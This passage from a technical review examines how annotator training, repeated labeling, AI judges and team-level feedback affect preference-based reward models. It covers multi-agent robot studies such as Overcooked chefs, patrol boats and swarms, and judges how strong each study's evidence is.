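Labels that agreed more closely with a rule didn't always produce a better reward model. After partial-return training, the learned rewards often led to poor driving, apparently because too few clips ended early at the destination. Adding 50 artificial labels for pairs with such clips helped. The practical experiments also had only nine or ten people per group after screening. The experiment on wording excluded 33 of 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The results therefore describe people who understood the task, and a developer would have to pay for that screening too.

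Training annotators could change the preferences their labels are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a preference, not the underlying reward function. Their experiment supports this to some extent, because every group learned the same points system. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is also ambiguous, and a more precise question may simply tell people what the developer wants to know.

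But the researchers chose the points system, so the experiment can't show whether training changes what people want when they bring their own values. In the follow-up survey, participants rated how often they agreed that the taught rule picked the better path, with 7 meaning always. People trained on regret averaged 6.6, but those trained on partial return averaged only 4.8. The partial-return group followed its rule more often while agreeing with it less. If annotators record choices they wouldn't endorse on reflection, training has added label noise even though the labels fit the model better.

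A reasonable compromise is to teach annotators how to read the material and what the question means, but not what to value. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did something like this by asking people for their overall preference without suggesting that more personalized answers were better.

### Three labels on one pair, or one label on three

With a fixed budget, each repeated label means one fewer new pair can be labeled. Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels, and annotators are right 80% of the time with independent errors. The developer could label 3,000 pairs once each with 80% accuracy, or label 1,000 pairs three times each and take the majority vote, which gives 89.6% accuracy.

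The majority-vote dataset is cleaner but less useful. For close pairs, a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², so the 3,000 single labels are worth about 1,080 clean ones, and the 1,000 majority labels are worth about 627. Most of the loss comes from voting, which treats a 2–1 split like a 3–0 result. Training on all three votes separately recovers the value of about 1,080 clean labels, but those votes cover fewer kinds of answer. Labeling new pairs is therefore the better default when pairs are cheap to collect and the goal is a single reward model.

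Repeated labels are worth buying when the developer needs to know how people disagree. On MultiPref, *ResponseRank* also measured preference strength by the agreement between each pair's four annotators. This improved the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match an ordinary model. The result is good evidence for using repeated labels that already exist, but it doesn't show that they were worth buying, because the ordinary model wasn't trained on four times as many pairs with one label each.

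A mixed design would spend most of the budget on new pairs and have a random sample of pairs labeled again to estimate agreement and reliability. The sample should be random because repeating only suspicious-looking pairs would exaggerate how much people disagree.

### AI labels and AI advice

Language models don't get tired, and they can label far more pairs than people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 labelled examples, and compares how well the model and each annotator match the other annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method.

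That is strong evidence that models can often match a typical annotator, although trying several models and prompts makes it easier for one to pass. The test measures agreement with people, so it can't detect a mistake that people and the model share. Calderon and colleagues suggest variants for comparing a model with a single expert and for respecting minority opinions.

AI labels may contain fewer errors than human labels, but the errors may be more alike. Suppose people are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, while a model is right 90% of the time and always fails on the same pairs. A majority vote of five people is right 94% of the time, but a vote of five copies of the model is still right only 90% of the time. If the model's failures all involve one kind of answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to prefer the wrong answer in those cases. The same concern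 applies to the vision-language model used for robots in *TREND*.

Some uniform errors are easy to remove once the developer knows about them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information, has an AI judge score each pair of answers in both orders and averages the results. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.3, but the judge adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. A leads by 0.8 when it comes first and trails by 0.2 when it comes second, so the average is the correct 0.3. If the judge instead adds 0.5 to the longer answer, and B is longer, A trails by 0.2 in both orders and averaging doesn't remove the error.

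People and models can also share the work of judging answers. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* compare two answers, mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or leaves out something the task needs, and explain why. In one version of the method, an AI judge uses these notes to score new answers to the same request. A single human judgment, careful or careless, can then affect the scores of many answers.

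Showing AI advice to annotators before they choose is riskier. The advice may help them notice mistakes, but if they defer to it, as some people in the MT-Bench study may have done, their labels just copy the model's choices. A developer can distinguish these effects by recording each person's choice before showing the advice, and by including some pairs with known answers on which the advice is wrong.

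## Feedback on teams and cooperating robots

Developers also train teams of agents, such as robots that share a room or boats that guard an island. An annotator who compares two clips of a team usually gives one label for the whole team. That label can be wrong for the same reasons as a label for a single agent, and even a correct label doesn't show which members did well.

### What one label teaches two robots

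Suppose two robots are clearing a table, and each earns a point for every plate it carries.

| Segment | First robot | Second robot | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The team does better in A. With β = 1, an annotator who watches the whole team picks A 73% of the time. Someone who watches only the second robot compares 0 with 1 and picks B 73% of the time, while someone who watches only the first picks A 88% of the time. The same person can therefore be reliable on one pair and misled on the next. A β that varies with the pair can represent this.

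Suppose the label correctly favours A. A reward model that adds up the two robots' scores will raise both scores for A and lower both for B. But the second robot did nothing in A and something useful in B, so the model wrongly raises its score for doing nothing and lowers its score for useful work. Researchers call the problem of working out how much each member contributed, when the learner sees only a result for the whole team, the credit assignment problem.

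More labels on the same pair can show that A is 1 point better overall, but not that the first robot did 2 points better in A and the second did 1 point worse. The labels would be the same if each robot had improved by half a point. A pair in which only one robot changes helps. Suppose that in a new segment, C, the first robot again carries three plates but the second now carries one. Any preference for C over A must then be due to the second robot.

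Contributions don't always add up this neatly. If lifting a table takes two robots, neither can lift it alone. Game theorists often divide the credit by the Shapley value, which averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. If the lift is worth 2 points, the robot that joins second adds both, and each robot joins second in half the orders, so each gets 1.

### Letting one member change at a time

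*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies which recordings a team needs to learn from. Every agent has its own label for each pair of team segments. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

They proved that recordings of the equilibrium alone aren't enough, because the learner can't tell whether a different move by one agent would have paid off. The recordings are enough if they also cover every way a single agent could depart from the equilibrium. When there is only one agent, recordings of its best policy can be enough.

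The researchers tested this on two simulated agents in a kitchen from the game Overcooked. They trained the agents on four sets of 960 recorded runs.

| Recordings | Final score |
|---|---|
| Equal parts expert teams, expert teams with one weaker member, weaker teams and random teams | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
| Half expert teams, a quarter with one weaker member, a quarter random | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
| Three-quarters expert teams, a quarter random | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
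| Expert teams only | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

The second and third sets differ in only a quarter of their runs, where a weaker player replaced one expert. That change raised the score from 35 to 222, and from 50 to 215 with a second learning method. The expert-only set probably failed partly because two expert runs are so alike that a label comparing them is close to random. Variety mattered less in other games, including a game of tag that needed precise movement, where the share of expert play mattered more.

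Zhang and colleagues simulated the labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the game's scores, so the labels contain no errors from annotators overlooking an agent. Separate labels also don't solve the credit problem when all agents share one goal, because each agent's label then reflects the same team result.

### One wrong label, several misled robots

When a team of robots shares one label per pair, a flipped label misleads every robot at once. Suppose five robots learn from labels with a flip rate of 20%. With shared labels, all five are misled on 20% of pairs. If each robot has its own label and the errors are independent, one robot in five is still misled on average, but all five are misled together on only about three pairs in 10,000.

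Separate labels also have drawbacks. All five robots learn the right lesson from only 33% of pairs when labels are separate, compared with 80% when they are shared. This could matter for a task that fails unless every robot cooperates. Separate labels also require five times as many judgments.

In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who can change a fixed share of the records. Each record contains a label for every agent, so one altered record can mislead the whole team. They proved limits on how much the agents could still gain in total by changing their policies one at a time.

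If the recordings cover all kinds of behaviour, the limit on the damage grows almost in proportion to the share of altered records. If they cover only the equilibrium and changes by single agents, the limit grows with the square root of that share, so cutting the share from 4% to 1% would only halve the limit instead of reducing it by about three-quarters. The limit also grows with the number of agents, but it is the sum of every agent's possible gain, so the limit per agent doesn't have to grow. These limits are worst-case guarantees, not estimates of the harm from careless annotators. Nika and colleagues call research on multi-agent RLHF "remarkably limited".

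In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of random flips when training five simulated boats to stop five faster intruders from reaching an island. They marked each boat in a run as good or poor, then trained the reward model to score every good boat above every poor one.

With three good boats and two poor ones, this gives six comparisons. If the annotator wrongly marks a good boat as poor, there are still six comparisons, but two of them wrongly rank one good boat above another. The other four are correct, so one wrong mark does not reverse all the comparisons.

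A program written by ChatGPT gave the marks by checking whether the boats stayed inside a circle, avoided crossing each other's paths dangerously, and took one intruder each. The table shows how accurately the reward model predicted the preferences.

| Training labels | Staying in the circle | Not crossing | One intruder each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per team, no flips | 99.9% | 80.6% | 84.0% |
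| One label per boat, no flips | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| One label per boat, 1% flipped | 99.6% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| One label per boat, 5% flipped | 99.8% | 97.2% | 91.4% |
| One label per boat, 10% flipped | 99.0% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

For the two rules about how boats interact, labels on individual boats worked better with 10% of them flipped than team labels did with none flipped. This is good evidence for judging team members separately, although some of the advantage may come from having more comparisons per run. Random flips are also an easy test for a reward model trained on 10,000 runs because they tend to average out, unlike the errors of a person who always watches the nearest boat.

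Kim and colleagues didn't test how the flips affected the boats' behaviour. With clean labels, training raised the share of behaviour that met each rule by about 5 to 8 percentage points, and the boats protected the island about as often as before, or slightly more. When the researchers gave the learned reward too much weight, the success rate fell to zero.

### Asking which robot contributed more

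Another way to assign credit is to compare the members of one team with each other. In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed an AI model the camera views of two robots and asked which robot was contributing more. They asked about each pair in both orders to offset any bias towards the first image, then fitted a Bradley–Terry score for each robot.

The method converts the scores into shares of the credit. If the scores matched the plates in the earlier example, the first robot would get 95% of the credit in segment A and the second 5%, while in segment B each would get half. Each would also get half if the count were three plates each, so the shares don't measure how well the team did. The robots learn that from the task's own reward.

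The extra reward depends on how a robot's share changes from one moment to the next, and these rewards largely cancel out by the end of a run. In theory, wrong judgments can therefore slow learning but can't change which policy is best, as long as the extra reward follows a fixed rule. Most methods based on preference labels lack this protection, because the labels define the goal.

In simulated tasks with two to four robots, the trained teams succeeded at herding sheep about 70% of the time and at the other two tasks about half the time. Rival methods stayed below 50% on all three. When the AI model scored each robot directly, learning was less steady and results were worse overall, which supports using comparisons instead.

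The best AI models' judgments matched the programmed contributions more than 70% of the time. About 9% of the sets of three judgments formed contradictory cycles, compared with 25% for random judgments. Mistakes were most common when all the robots faced a wall, and asking the model again about such views may only repeat the mistake.

### A team that keeps changing

When agents learn together, each one's best behaviour depends on what the others are currently doing. Suppose two robots need to go through a narrow door. Early in training, the first robot hesitates, so annotators correctly prefer clips in which the second goes ahead. Later, the first learns to go through quickly, and the robots collide if the second still goes ahead. The old labels were correct when the annotators gave them, but training on them now encourages behaviour that causes collisions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge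 that their comparisons don't remove this problem.

People may also change how they give feedback as an agent improves. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise). The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two attempts, depending on the participant's group. On the third attempt, every participant saw the same acceptable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

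| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Average rating of the next first step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The participants praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. A reward model that gave the step one fixed value would treat these ratings as contradictory, although people were sensibly judging progress.

MacGlashan and colleagues treat feedback as a judgment of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2 points. The middle one should get +1 from a trainer if the agent usually takes the worst action, and −1 if it usually takes the best. Comparing two clips side by side should make feedback depend less on the agent's past behaviour, but the experiment tested only ratings.

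### Advice in words from people who know the task

A person watching a team may see that two robots are getting in each other's way, but can't explain that by choosing between two clips. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, ICML) instead lets people comment in ordinary language. The method doesn't use preference labels, but it has to deal with many of the same problems of assigning credit and handling unreliable feedback.

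Three simulated chefs in Overcooked must find and chop ingredients, then deliver a salad. Each chef sees only a small area around itself, and the team earns most of its points by delivering the right salad. Training pauses at most five times for human feedback, after blocks of about 5,000 practice runs.

1. A person watches videos of the chefs and comments on what they should do differently.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, works out whether each comment is for one chef or the whole team.
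3. It turns the comment into a reward by filling in a template. The templates can reward a chef for getting closer to something, for taking a certain action, or for bringing an object into a certain state. If the person says that the red chef should fetch the onion, that chef loses reward for being far from the onion.
4. The new reward joins the task's own reward and those from earlier comments, each with its own weight.
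5. The chefs practise again. If their score on the original task has gone up, the newest comment gets more weight, and otherwise it gets less.

Older comments also lose weight, which makes sense when the chefs' behaviour keeps changing. With a decay factor of 0.9, the method multiplies a comment's weight by 0.9 after the next comment, by 0.81 after the second and by 0.73 after the third. Apart from rescaling, the three multiplications together leave about 53% of the original weight.

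The experiments used a roomy kitchen, a cramped one, and one divided by a barrier that forced chefs on either side to cooperate. M³HF beat all three rival methods on both recipes tested in each kitchen. The table shows results for the harder recipe, a salad of lettuce, onion and tomato, in the divided kitchen.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round of comments, at the start | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
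| Comments converted directly into rewards | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| GPT-4o interprets the comments, without adjusting weights by performance | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Full M³HF | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

The same learning algorithm without comments scored 27.4 after 1,000 rounds of training. Repeated comments therefore helped a great deal, and so did adjusting their weights. But that adjustment depends on the task's real score, much as the Pac-Man program of Yamagata and colleagues relied on the game's points. A hand-written reward for picking up or chopping any ingredient also raised the score to 94.9 after 1,000 rounds, so some of the benefit of human comments may come from rewarding intermediate steps.

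To test poor feedback, the researchers simulated a person who wrongly told the chefs after every block that they had made the salads and had nothing to improve. The chefs then scored only slightly lower than the algorithm did without comments, which shows that M³HF can tolerate useless advice. A harder test would be a person who told all three chefs to fetch the same onion, because the chefs would then be rewarded for crowding together.

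Wang and colleagues also proved that bad advice can cause only a limited loss, while the gains from good advice add up. The proof assumes that the method accurately measures changes in the task score and that training nearly finds the best policy for each reward. The proof doesn't show that the loss will be small. The method adjusts only the newest comment's weight, and by a small amount, so a harmful comment could keep influencing the chefs for some time.

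M³HF assumes that the person starts out better at the task than the agents, though not perfect. That is reasonable when the chef agents can't yet make a salad, but less so once they have practised for thousands of runs. The check against the task score protects them from some outdated advice, but it would also reduce the weight of good advice that the score doesn't reward, such as a request to keep a safe distance even if cooking takes longer.

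Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, helped little when it replaced the person. It produced vague advice, such as improving coordination, while the human noticed that the chefs had the wrong vegetable and needed to chop it. Current models may do better.

### Teams that seem friendly

People may prefer a team of robots for reasons that have little to do with how quickly it finishes. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) showed 90 people simulated teams of ten robots searching for a hidden area. The observers knew that every robot was supposed to reach the area as quickly as possible. They rated each team's warmth and competence, and how much they would prefer it as a team.

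An increase of one standard deviation in perceived competence was associated with a 0.92 increase in the preference rating, compared with 0.74 for perceived warmth and only 0.12 for the team's actual speed in finishing. Robots seemed warmer when they spent longer sharing the area's location, and more competent when they spread out. How fast each robot moved made no clear difference to either impression.

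These numbers probably understate how much people cared about results. A team may look competent because it finishes quickly, and the analysis then counts that effect of speed as an effect of perceived competence. The same people also gave all the ratings, so someone who liked a team may have scored it highly on everything.

Preferring a warm team also isn't obviously a mistake. Warmth may be part of the latent preference when people are asked which robots they would like to work with. But if the developer wants to know which team searches better, warmth is a source of bias, and a reward model trained on such judgments could teach robots to look helpful at the expense of finishing the search. Miyauchi and colleagues collected ratings but didn't train robots on them.

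In a second study, 16 people each controlled one robot in the team. Compared with the observers, they gave lower ratings to the teams that had seemed both warm and competent, and higher ratings to those that had seemed neither. Joining the team may have changed their impressions, but the researchers chose the teams partly for their high or low ratings in the first study, where each had only about 11 raters. Teams chosen this way tend to get less extreme ratings the second time, even if joining the team doesn't change anyone's impression.

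A person's skill could also affect what they prefer. Someone who handles parts quickly may want a robot that passes the next one immediately, while a beginner may want it to wait. Both labels would be correct, and treating either as noise would make the robot worse for the person who gave it. The second study can't show whether this happens, because it didn't compare the preferences of skilled and unskilled operators.

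### One robot reward for many users

A separate policy for each user would respect such differences, but a manufacturer may have to test every policy for safety. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* presents a method called PREC, which keeps the number of policies small by sharing a reward model among similar users.

PREC alternates between assigning users to groups and fitting each group's reward model. Suppose one group's model gives each of a user's ten labels a 70% probability, and another group's model gives each 50%. If the two groups seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the user belongs to the first are now 1.4¹⁰, or about 29 to 1. Each user's labels also slightly influence the other groups' models, so a small group's model doesn't depend entirely on a handful of labels.

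The users in the experiments were 30 programs that gave different weights to three qualities, such as steadiness and energy efficiency. Each gave 50 or 100 labels of "good" or "bad" to short clips of one of four simulated robots. The researchers compared two, three and five groups with a single shared reward and with methods that tailored rewards to each user.

With three or five groups, PREC gave the best results for the average user and for the worst-off 30%. The advantage largely remained when the researchers made 16% or 28% of the labels wrong. Both parts of the method, a shared representation of movement and a safeguard for small groups, seemed to help. On one walking robot, the worst-off users' average satisfaction was 0.48 out of 1 with both parts and 0.19 with neither.

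Grouping users protects a minority better than treating its labels as errors, as long as there are enough groups. If a developer allows three groups and users have four different preferences, some users who disagree will still have to share a group. Unlike PrefMoE, PREC also considers who gave each label. Neither method resolves conflicts between two people who want different things from the same robot team at the same time.

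### How much comes from real people and real robots

There is very little evidence from physical robots. MacGlashan and colleagues used human praise and punishment to teach five behaviours to a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action about 30 times a second. Their results show that feedback can work despite noisy camera images and delayed human reactions, but the robot had no teammates.

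Wang and colleagues tested their method on two physical robots that had to enter a room without colliding. They trained the robots in a simulated copy of the room, with an AI model as the judge. The real robots succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts, or 64%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

In *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026), twenty students and researchers at one university drew shapes on a tablet and watched a real team of robots arrange itself to match. A drawing specifies where the robots should go, so the system did not need to infer a reward from labels.

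| Study | Source of feedback | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated annotators | Simulated teams |
| Kim and colleagues, on boats | A program applying fixed rules | Simulated team |
| Wang and colleagues, on M³HF | Human comments; simulated poor comments | Simulated team |
| Miyauchi and colleagues | Ratings from 106 people, not used for training | Simulated teams |
| Kim and colleagues, on PREC | Simulated users | Simulated single robots |
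| MacGlashan and colleagues | Human praise and punishment | One real robot |
| Wang and colleagues, on MARS-RA | AI comparisons | Simulated teams; two real robots in the final test |
| *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* | Drawings by 20 people | Real team |

None of these experiments trained a physical team on people's preference labels, so they can't show how often such labels are wrong. Simulated annotators can also consider every robot at every moment, while a person in the room may have their back to one.
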